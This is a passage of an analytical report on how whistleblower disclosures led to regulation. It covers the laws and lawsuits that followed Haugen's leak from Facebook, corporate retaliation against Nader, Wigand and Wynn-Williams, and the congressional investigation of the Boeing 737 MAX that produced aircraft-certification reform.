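The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act nine months before the first article came out. The proposal already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services created, pay for an independent audit every year, and give data to approved academic researchers. It also allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act's requirements for audits and researcher access therefore did not come from the leak.

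Several provisions did change between the leak and the Act's adoption on 19 October 2022:

- Platforms may not show minors advertisements based on profiling.
- Risk assessments must cover serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, which the proposal had not mentioned in those terms.
- Researchers at some non-profit bodies, as well as universities, can apply for data.

The second change is the closest to Haugen's evidence. The idea behind the first is older, since the European Parliament had asked the Commission in October 2020 to consider phasing out targeted advertising. Haugen probably helped supporters of a strict law while they were still negotiating, but we can't tell from the timing alone which amendments would have failed without her. The Commission has since used the Act against the company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In May 2024, the Commission opened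 proceedings over whether Facebook and Instagram adequately protected minors.

Britain published its draft bill in May 2021, four months before the leak. The draft already required platforms to assess risks to children, put the communications regulator, Ofcom, in charge and allowed fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Haugen told the committee in London she was worried that it excluded paid advertising. The full bill, introduced in March 2022, added a duty to prevent fraudulent advertisements. This was much less than she wanted, and consumer campaigners had been demanding it for some time.

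The March 2022 bill also made managers who withhold information from Ofcom criminally liable sooner than planned. But later that year, ministers dropped the duties covering legal but harmful material for adults after critics called them a threat to free speech. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, 25 months after the first article. Its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025.

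### The US Congress and the states

Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the senators who led the subcommittee that heard Haugen, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Its central provision is a duty of care. In the current version, according to MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026), platforms would have to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors. Civil liberties groups fear that companies would respond by removing lawful material that teenagers need, for example on sexuality or mental health.

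The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the duty of care. Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate" (*House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, MediaPost, 2026).

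A Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate version on 5 August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). By mid-November, senators were trying to attach a different measure, on child sexual exploitation, to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

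State legislatures acted faster, but their laws faced legal challenges. In September 2022, California passed a law that required online services to consider children's interests in their design. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, sued, and a federal judge blocked the law on free-speech grounds in 2023 and again in March 2025. California passed a narrower law in 2024 that restricts personalised feeds for minors, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025.

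### The trials of 2026

The clearest American result came through state attorneys general, who could sue under existing consumer protection statutes. In October 2021, Haugen's lawyer confirmed that some of the documents had gone to attorneys general in states including California, Vermont and Tennessee (BusinessWorld, *Whistleblower says Facebook put profit before reining in hate speech*). All three were among the eight states that led an investigation of Meta announced the next month. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, says the investigation followed newspaper reports, first by the *Journal*. It led to a federal lawsuit in 2023 accusing Meta of designing addictive features and hiding the harm.

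As in the tobacco cases, the lawsuits let plaintiffs obtain documents that no whistleblower had copied. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed. That concern is reasonable, because people who know they are taking part in such a study may report what they expect to feel. Still, the study came closer to testing cause and effect than the Instagram survey had.

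Juries began to rule in March 2026. One in Los Angeles ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms, Instagram and YouTube, since childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed the jury documents in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and others discussed attracting and keeping young users. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports thousands of similar lawsuits.

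That month, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered safeguards for the state's children, including a limit of 90 hours of use a month, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. Haugen had less to do with this case, because it grew out of an undercover investigation in which state staff posed online as a 13-year-old girl.

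The states' federal trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. It lasted eight days before Meta settled with about fifty attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the agreement with the 29 states in the federal case the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if rival platforms accept comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The guaranteed part averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

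The product changes may matter more than the money. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide "like" counts from minors and may not make misleading statements about its safety features.

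An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can examine raw data and internal documents and can take concerns directly to the states. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents and researchers are unlikely to see the evidence.

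Critics disagree about whether the settlement goes too far or not far enough. Bansal and Hendrix quote a Stanford researcher who says it leaves infinite scroll in place, while Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objects to the age checks it adds to the platforms. By this report's standard, the settlement combines punishment under existing law with outside checking and a power to change the product. It came almost five years after the first article, and it binds only Meta.

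### Later Meta whistleblowers

Several more people came forward in 2025. In April, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director whom Meta had taken to arbitration over her memoir, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had misled Congress about its dealings with China. In September, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued Meta, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data. Meta denied both accounts.

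The disclosure most relevant to Haugen's came the same month from current and former employees who had studied children's use of virtual reality. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to the Senate that after the 2021 leak Meta's lawyers had begun screening, and sometimes blocking, research on sensitive subjects. Meta replied that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. That figure shows that research continued, but not which questions the lawyers ruled out.

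If the two researchers are right, the leak made the next leak less likely to contain anything useful, because a company can avoid producing an embarrassing slide by not running the survey. This strengthens the case for laws like the Digital Services Act, which require a company to assess risks even if it would rather not know the results.

### Choosing the first recipient

A source can approach several recipients, as Haugen did, but the order matters. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, cover only people who have already reported to the SEC. Filing there first gives the source some protection before the company starts looking for them, though it does not make a later leak to a newspaper lawful. Starting with a private report also leaves the other choices open, which matters because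 publication cannot be undone.

| First recipient | When it suits | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | An existing law already covers the conduct | Months pass without a request for documents or an interview |
| Legislature | A committee has a bill, or members ready to write one | Hearings take place, but nobody issues a subpoena or drafts a text |
| Press | The public can understand the documents, and the source can cope with being identified | Articles appear, but no public body asks for the evidence |
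| Foreign government | It is already writing a law, and the company does business there | Politicians quote the leak, but the draft stays the same |

A regulator would be the natural first choice for someone who still works at the company and needs protection. But the regulator may tell the source nothing for months, and the source may then have to go elsewhere. Haugen was probably right to start with the press, since she had no single violation to report and was about to leave anyway. The Senate and the states probably would not have acted so quickly without the *Journal*'s articles.

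Foreign legislatures produced the broadest laws in her case, but they had started work before she arrived. A source who approaches a legislature with no bill under way can expect much less. State attorneys general fit none of the four rows neatly. They act as regulators, but voters elect most of them, and a widely publicized case can help their careers. They were the only American officials to turn the documents into binding duties on Meta nationwide.

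## Withstanding retaliation: General Motors, Ralph Nader and Jeffrey Wigand

Facebook's spokesmen criticised Frances Haugen, but the company never sued her. Other companies have gone much further. In 1966 detectives working for General Motors (GM) investigated the private life of Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had criticised its cars. Thirty years later, Brown & Williamson circulated a dossier on Jeffrey Wigand, its former research chief. Both campaigns became public and hurt the companies, and GM's probably helped Congress pass a stronger law. These two cases don't show that retaliation usually backfires, because the public seldom hears about it when it works.

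### What *Unsafe at Any Speed* argued

In the early 1960s the federal government regulated the safety of trains, ships and aircraft but left cars to the states. More than half the states had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022).

Nader argued that a car's design largely determined how badly people were hurt in a crash. He drew on research into the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the car. Engineers already knew how to make this collision less deadly, with features such as seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse on impact. Nader accused the manufacturers of neglecting these features while spending heavily on styling.

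His first chapter was about GM's Chevrolet Corvair. Pop History Dig gives its title as "The Sporty Corvair: The One-Car Accident", meaning a crash involving no other car. The early Corvair had its engine at the back and a rear suspension that let the wheels tilt. In a hard turn, the outer wheel could fold under the car and lose its grip, making the car spin or roll over. More than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair were under way when Nader wrote the book, according to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*. By March 1966, GM had won two, lost one and settled one.

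Nader had never worked for a car maker, although people in the industry supplied some of his material. While writing the book, he was an unpaid adviser to Abraham Ribicoff's Senate subcommittee on traffic safety.

### How the detectives were caught

GM retained a Washington law firm, which paid $6,700 to hire Vincent Gillen, a private detective who had once worked for the FBI. Gillen wrote to his agents that their job was to find out what made Nader "tick", including his politics, drinking, drug use and sex life. The agents contacted almost 60 of Nader's friends and relatives, pretending to check his background for an employer. They asked why he was unmarried at 32 and, because his parents were Lebanese immigrants, looked for signs of antisemitism. Nader said two women had tried to lure him into compromising situations, which Gillen denied.

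In February 1966 the detectives followed Nader into a Senate office building, and guards threw them out. Nader first testified to Ribicoff's subcommittee on 10 February, and *Auto safety crusader Ralph Nader testifies before Congress* records that news reports about the detectives appeared shortly afterwards. At first nobody could say who had hired the detectives, but reporters kept asking, and on 9 March GM admitted that it had ordered the investigation.

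The company called the inquiry "routine", according to Daugherty, and said it had wanted to know whether Nader represented people suing over the Corvair. Representing them could have raised a question of legal ethics, but GM also asked about his drinking, which was unnecessary for answering that question.

Ribicoff called GM's executives to a hearing on 22 March. James Roche, the company's president, apologised and said he had not known about the detectives. Later in the six-hour hearing he returned and promised that GM would not investigate its critics in future. Ribicoff complained that the detectives had looked into his life too. Time reports that he told Nader, "they haven't found a damn thing wrong with you".

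Nader sued GM. His allegations, listed in the American Museum of Tort Law's *Nader v. General Motors Corp., 1970*, included phone tapping and harassing calls. New York's highest court allowed part of the privacy claim to proceed. *Nader v. General Motors Corp* (Fuld, 1970) held that gathering information about someone invades their privacy only if the information is confidential and the method is unreasonably intrusive. By that test, much of what Gillen's agents did was lawful. GM settled later that year for $425,000, and Nader used the money to fund consumer groups.

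### What the 1966 act required

When General Motors' surveillance of Nader came out, Ribicoff's hearings had already been running for a year and the Johnson administration had its own bill. But the Levin Center says Nader's book attracted little notice at first and became a best-seller only after the surveillance was revealed. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Nader said the affair outraged members of Congress and "helped the legislation". The Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 365 to 0. Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966, less than six months after Roche's apology.

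The act required the government to issue safety standards and banned the sale of new cars that did not meet them. Inspectors could enter factories and demand safety documents. Manufacturers had to tell the government and owners about safety defects, although Congress did not require free repairs until 1974. Early standards covered shoulder and lap belts, dual brakes, safer door latches and collapsible steering columns.

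In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards and attach a label saying so, and no official has to approve a car before it goes on sale. The regulator then buys a sample of cars from dealers, tests them and can order a recall. European countries instead use type approval, under which an authority must approve each model first. Self-certification is faster and cheaper, but it leaves the first judgment to a company that wants its cars to pass. It works reasonably well for cars because many of the standards describe a physical test that anyone with the equipment can repeat. One standard limits how far the steering column may move backwards when a car hits a barrier at 30 miles an hour.

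The penalties were weak. The original act capped fines at $400,000 for a related series of violations, and GM had made a profit of about $1.7 billion in 1964. Congress also rejected criminal penalties for wilful violations.

### Whether the act saved lives

The Levin Center cites a claim by the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group that Nader helped to found, that the changes reduced deaths by 80% and saved more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. These figures are almost certainly far too high. The 80% matches the fall in deaths per mile driven, from about 5.5 per 100 million miles to 1.1. Annual deaths fell by only about a third, because Americans were driving much more. You get roughly 3.5 million by assuming that, without the changes, the 1966 rate would have lasted for 48 years. But the rate had been falling for most of the previous four decades, and roads, emergency medicine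 and drink-driving laws all improved after 1966.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced deaths. He used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how the death rate varied with factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He then projected the rate for the years after the act and found that actual deaths up to 1972 were no lower than projected. He attributed this to people driving less carefully in safer cars. Occupants were more likely to survive a crash, he argued, but there were more crashes and more pedestrians died.

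Other researchers found that his result depended heavily on how he set up the calculation. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber changed the mathematical form of his equations and found that the standards had saved lives. In 1981 Leon Robertson had compared cars built before the standards with cars built after them, all on the road in the same years, and estimated that regulation had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. He found no matching rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Older cars may have had riskier drivers, though, which would make his estimate too high.

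In a 2015 study for the federal car-safety agency, Charles Kahane estimated the effect of each safety device separately. He estimated that together they saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That figure includes devices that manufacturers fitted before any law required them, and belts saved far more people once states made drivers wear them. Peltzman was probably right that some people take more risks in a safer car, but the later evidence does not support his claim that this cancelled out the benefit.

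The same agency undermined Nader's best-known example, the early Corvair. In 1972 it reported on tests of the car against other small cars of the period, including the Ford Falcon and the Volkswagen Beetle, and concluded that the Corvair handled no worse and was not unusually likely to roll over. Nader rejected the finding. Neither his argument about the second collision nor the act depended on the Corvair. But GM evidently had a respectable technical defence in 1966, and hardly anyone listened to it once the detectives were in the news. Time later wrote that the affair fostered the impression that GM was not interested in safety.

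### Brown & Williamson's dossier on Jeffrey Wigand

Wigand led research at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in March 1993. His severance included health insurance, which he badly needed because one of his daughters had a serious medical condition. That autumn the company accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement by discussing his severance with a former colleague. It suspended his benefits and sued him. He signed a stricter agreement to get the benefits back.

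He still helped the FDA in secret, and in August 1995 he recorded an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*. He said that Thomas Sandefur, his former chief executive, had lied to Congress about nicotine. CBS's lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for persuading Wigand to break his contract, which American law calls tortious interference. Truth, a defence to libel, might not have protected CBS against this claim. It could even have increased the damages, since true secrets would hurt the company more. CBS was also about to be sold to Westinghouse, and critics suspected that its executives did not want a huge lawsuit to disrupt the deal. On 12 November the programme ran without the interview.

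Wigand then found a safer way to speak. On 29 November he testified under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, despite a Kentucky court order meant to silence him. The *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996. Since his main claims were now public, CBS had less to fear and broadcast the interview on 4 February.

Meanwhile, Brown & Williamson's investigators had compiled a 500-page dossier accusing Wigand of many kinds of misconduct, and the company offered it to journalists. Two *Journal* reporters, Suein Hwang and Milo Geyelin, checked the main accusations against public records and with people who knew the facts. They found little or contradictory evidence for many of them. According to the dossier, for example, Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. He had not, and the charge had been dismissed. The *Journal*'s article of 1 February was about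 the dossier itself. Even if the accusations had been true, they would have had little bearing on what Brown & Williamson knew about nicotine, and the papers that Merrell Williams had copied supported much of Wigand's account.

The company dropped its lawsuit in 1997 as part of settlement talks between the industry and the states. By then Wigand, who had earned a salary of about $300,000, was teaching high school for roughly a tenth of that. His evidence helped the FDA with its 1996 rule and the states with their lawsuits, but Congress did not pass the federal statute until 13 years after the broadcast.

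### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta used a contract to restrain Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. Facebook fired her in 2017, and in her severance agreement she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and to take disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court. In her lawsuit against Meta, *Complaint* (2026), Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress because she needed health cover and repayment of more than $300,000 in work expenses. Meta points to the $780,000 she accepted, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

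Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. Meta had asked for an emergency order four days earlier, and an arbitrator granted one on 12 March. It barred her from promoting the book or criticising Meta, whether or not her statements were true. She did not attend the hearing, and alleges that Meta sent the notice to an old email address it knew she did not use. The publisher had not signed the severance agreement, and the order required nothing of it (Babu, 2025, *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee*).

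The book sold 60,000 copies in its first week, according to the publisher's figures in KQED's *Controversial Facebook Insider Account by Former Official Has Strong First-Week Sales*. *Book By Muzzled Author on Facebook Sells 60,000 Copies* (Cader, 2025) gives an independent count of just over 18,500 hardcovers. Both figures can be right, because the publisher included e-books and audiobooks. The order probably increased sales by making the book news in the week it appeared, but we can't tell by how much. A memoir about Mark Zuckerberg might have sold well anyway, and Meta was drawing attention to it in other ways. A *Washington Post* critic said the company had contacted him repeatedly, which no other company had done in his 27 years of editing and reviewing.

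The order has been much more effective against Wynn-Williams herself. She says she has declined hundreds of invitations to speak about the book, and that one of Meta's lawyers photographed her at an event where she mentioned neither the book nor the company. ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026) reports that, according to her lawsuit, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the agreement. Meta says her claims are false and that she is using the legal process to sell books.

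She did testify to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, where Senator Josh Hawley said Meta had "gone scorched earth" to prevent her testimony, as quoted in Walsh's *Author Sells 60K Copies in 1 Week*. But Wynn-Williams says the arbitrator had suggested a week earlier that she could not have informal discussions with American or European legislators, because they might repeat the book's claims. She also turned down invitations from the British and European parliaments. The restriction on informal discussions could matter more than the lost publicity, since legislators and their staff often learn what to ask, and what to put in a bill, from private conversations.

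The full arbitration hearing was due in October 2026. On 4 December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) still described her as under the order.

### When retaliation backfires

Retaliation can backfire only if someone discovers it. Senate guards caught GM's detectives, and Brown & Williamson handed its dossier to reporters who were willing to check it. Meta published the arbitrator's order on its own website.

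Retaliation also helps the critic when it is easier to understand than the original complaint. Senators who couldn't judge a rear suspension could still understand a detective asking about Nader's sex life. People may then assume that the company has something to hide. The Corvair tests are a reason to be careful with that inference, because a company can behave badly towards a critic who is partly wrong.

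Finally, retaliation can give legislators a witness and a reason to summon the company, provided the person targeted can still testify. Ribicoff could have questioned Roche about brakes and steering columns at any time, but the surveillance of a Senate witness was an affront to the Senate itself.

*Making censorship backfire* (Sue Curry Jansen and Brian Martin, 2003) describes how powerful organisations try to limit this kind of outrage by hiding what they did, discrediting the target, offering an innocent explanation, intimidating people or moving the dispute into official channels. GM's innocent explanation failed because Gillen had put his instructions in writing. Brown & Williamson's attempt to discredit Wigand failed when reporters checked the claims. Meta chose an official channel and has been the most successful of the three companies at keeping its critic quiet.

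Some people silenced by companies became known only years later. In 1983 a journal accepted a paper in which Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company made him withdraw the paper and closed his laboratory the next year. He kept quiet for a decade because of a confidentiality agreement, until Philip Morris released him from it so that he could testify to Henry Waxman's subcommittee in April 1994.

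Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper thyroid drugs worked as well as a leading brand. Her research contract let the brand's manufacturer block publication. In January 1995 she withdrew her paper from JAMA after the university's lawyers told her it would not defend her. That same month, Brown & Williamson demanded its documents back from the university, which chose to fight the demand. Unlike Stanton Glantz, Dong had signed a contract with the company that objected. Her paper appeared in 1997, after a newspaper reported the dispute.

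DeNoble's story came out through Congress and Dong's through a reporter, and we don't know how many similar stories never came out. Nader told the Academy of Achievement that GM had used the same detective firm against about 25 other critics. None of them became famous for it. Famous cases therefore make retaliation look riskier for companies than it is. A clause in a severance agreement is much harder for outsiders to notice than a detective in a Senate corridor, so quiet methods probably backfire less often.

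One early sign that a company's retaliation is working is that reporters stop asking about the evidence and focus on the whistleblower's character. Another is that the whistleblower stops answering legislators' questions or accepts a settlement that requires silence.

### Choices for the person exposed

Anonymity protects a whistleblower as long as the company can't work out who had access to the information. But an anonymous source can't easily testify, and the public can't see retaliation against someone it has never heard of. Haugen stayed anonymous for the first three weeks of the *Journal*'s series, then came forward at a time she chose. That is often a good compromise, but anyone who tries it risks being named by the company first.

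It is best to see a lawyer before copying anything or talking to a reporter. The lawyer can work out which agreements apply and which parts a court would refuse to enforce. Wynn-Williams says she relied on Meta's public statements in 2018 and 2022 that it had relaxed its rules on arbitration and non-disparagement, but those statements did not prevent the order against her. A company's announcement does not release anyone from a signed contract, so any release should be in writing. A lawyer who is ready before publication can also respond to an emergency application, and in Wynn-Williams's case the order came five days after the filing. Wigand and Wynn-Williams both say they signed under pressure over health insurance, so it makes sense to arrange other cover first if possible.

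American law gives employees no general right to take company documents. Courts usually consider how the employee got the documents, how many they took, whom they gave them to and whether they could have preserved the evidence another way. Copies of one's own contract, pay records and performance reviews are normally the safest to keep, as are dated notes that describe events without including confidential material. Lawyers' advice to the company and customers' personal data are among the riskiest. A 2016 federal law protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected crime, but it does not cover giving them to a newspaper.

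Once a lawsuit is likely, whistleblowers should also avoid deleting anything, including their own messages. Just before the states' trial against Meta in August 2026, the company sought sanctions that would have barred a whistleblower from testifying because evidence had been lost. The judge refused and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

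## Turning news reports into an official investigation: the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. A week later, the *Seattle Times* reported serious flaws in a safety analysis that Boeing had given to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies new American aircraft.

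The newspaper relied on engineers who spoke anonymously, and it could not force Boeing to open its files. A committee of the House of Representatives could, and over the next 18 months it collected about 600,000 pages of records.

### How MCAS worked

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them farther forward on the wing, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To make it feel like an older 737, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS swivelled the horizontal tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

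The plane had two sensors that measured this angle, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used switches on the control column to bring it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times. That plane's two sensors had disagreed by about 20 degrees before take-off, so software that compared them could have caught the fault.

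Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the tail's motor. Boeing argued that pilots should have recognised a "runaway stabilizer", for which they had a standard checklist. The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew flying the same plane had cut the power and landed safely. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, had worked out what was wrong. A runaway stabilizer normally moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped and started, and the flight manuals did not mention MCAS.

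### What the *Seattle Times* found

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check on its behalf that an aircraft meets the rules. Boeing pays these authorized representatives, but they are supposed to act for the agency. Delegation can be reasonable, since a manufacturer's engineers often know the design best and the FAA has limited staff. The Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing’s 737 Max crisis*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, explains that the FAA had handed over routine tasks for years to free its specialists for the most important safety questions, but gave Boeing nearly complete control on the MAX.

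The *Seattle Times* story of 17 March, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb* (2020), reported that the MAX was about nine months behind a rival Airbus and that FAA managers pressed their engineers to delegate more work and review documents faster. The delegated work included the safety analysis of MCAS.

According to that analysis, MCAS could move the tail at most 0.6 degrees, out of a physical maximum of just under 5. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that the system needed more power. FAA engineers told the newspaper that they learned the new figure only after the Lion Air crash. The limit also applied to each activation separately, so two uncorrected activations were enough to push the tail to its stop.

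A second problem was that MCAS depended on one sensor, even though Boeing's own analysis rated a failure of MCAS during an extreme manoeuvre as "hazardous", meaning that it could kill a small number of passengers. The chance of a hazardous failure must be below one in 10 million, and engineers normally meet that standard by using at least two sensors.

Boeing replied that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS and that the story contained "significant mischaracterizations", but did not identify any. The reporter, Dominic Gates, had sent Boeing and the FAA the story's details before the second crash.

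The House committee opened its investigation within days of that crash, probably more because of the deaths than because of the article. But the article gave investigators specific questions to ask, such as who had known about the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

### What a congressional committee can demand

The US Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that Congress may compel people to testify when it needs information to legislate, even though the Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. Anyone who refuses a committee's subpoena risks prosecution for contempt, and lying to congressional investigators can be a crime even when the witness is not under oath.

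The Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, so a committee can publish company papers that a newspaper's lawyers might hold back. Brown & Williamson tried to make Henry Waxman surrender the documents Merrell Williams had copied, but the courts refused.

A congressional committee cannot fine a company or order it to change a product, and witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute contempt of Congress. The majority party normally controls subpoenas, so an investigation may end if the other party wins the House.

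The committee's description of its methods lists 12 letters requesting records and mentions no subpoenas. A company has good reason to answer a letter if it knows a subpoena may follow. Boeing produced nearly 550,000 pages. The FAA produced about 42,000, and the committee complained that the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, was slow and would not say how many more pages were coming.

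### What the House investigation added

The committee held five hearings and conducted two dozen formal interviews. Boeing's internal records showed what its staff had known and when:

- **November 2012:** A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in six later documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA.
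- **June 2013:** Minutes of a meeting warned that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed.
- **March 2016:** Managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

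The records also revealed a motive. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

Insiders provided some of the most useful evidence. One whistleblower gave the committee a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". In the same survey, 90% said they felt comfortable raising such pressure with their managers, which makes the result less damning, but 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

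Another insider, Ed Pierson, testified in public. He was a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, he had told the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane.

The committee published its final report in September 2020. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The harsher judgments, such as the charge of a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, are open to that objection, but the dates and test results come from Boeing's own records. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) recounts that an international panel of aviation regulators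 had reached similar conclusions about pressure on Boeing's representatives and poor communication with the FAA.

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee largely accepted this, and argued that the rules needed to change because a plane like the MAX could satisfy them. This was an argument for a new law, whereas a finding that rules had been broken might have led only to a fine.

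### From the findings to the 2020 act

The House took up a certification bill on 17 November 2020, two months after the report. The bill's section headings, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020), closely match those of the final law. Congress attached that law to a year-end spending bill, which President Donald Trump signed on 27 December, 21 months after the *Seattle Times* story. The table sets the committee's main findings beside the provisions of the U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) that address them.

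| Finding | Provision |
|---|---|
| FAA engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become | Manufacturers must disclose any system that moves flight controls without a pilot's command, and any later change that matters |
| Boeing relied on an assumed response time that its own test contradicted | The FAA must check assumptions about pilots before delegating work on critical systems |
| Flight manuals left out MCAS | Manuals must describe such systems and explain what to do if they fail |
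| Authorized representatives felt pressure from Boeing | The FAA must approve each new representative, and supervisors who interfere with them face fines |
| FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour | FAA staff can appeal certification decisions, and officials must disclose private contacts with the company during an appeal |

The act also banned bonuses for FAA staff who meet certification deadlines. Elias notes that the act repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the agency to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. Congress had passed that law in the same month as the Lion Air crash. The committee's report concentrated on Boeing and the FAA, but legislators had been pushing the agency for years to certify faster and delegate more.

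Each violation of the new disclosure duty carries a fine of up to $1 million. That is much less than the $400 million at stake in the Southwest contract, but the FAA can also refuse to certify a plane. The act kept delegation but added more checks on it. Of the four kinds of oversight, the act added disclosure and outside checking. The FAA already had the power to stop the product, and had grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

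### The door plug and what followed

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an exit opening that the airline did not need. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that workers at the Renton factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and never put them back. In 2025 it blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train and supervise factory workers, and said that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

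The blowout was a manufacturing failure, but most of the 2020 act deals with how the FAA approves designs. Pierson had warned about manufacturing at the same factory, and the committee had published his warning. The act addressed the problem indirectly by ordering the FAA to require safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks in design and production. The rule was due by early 2023, but the FAA issued it in April 2024, three months after the blowout.

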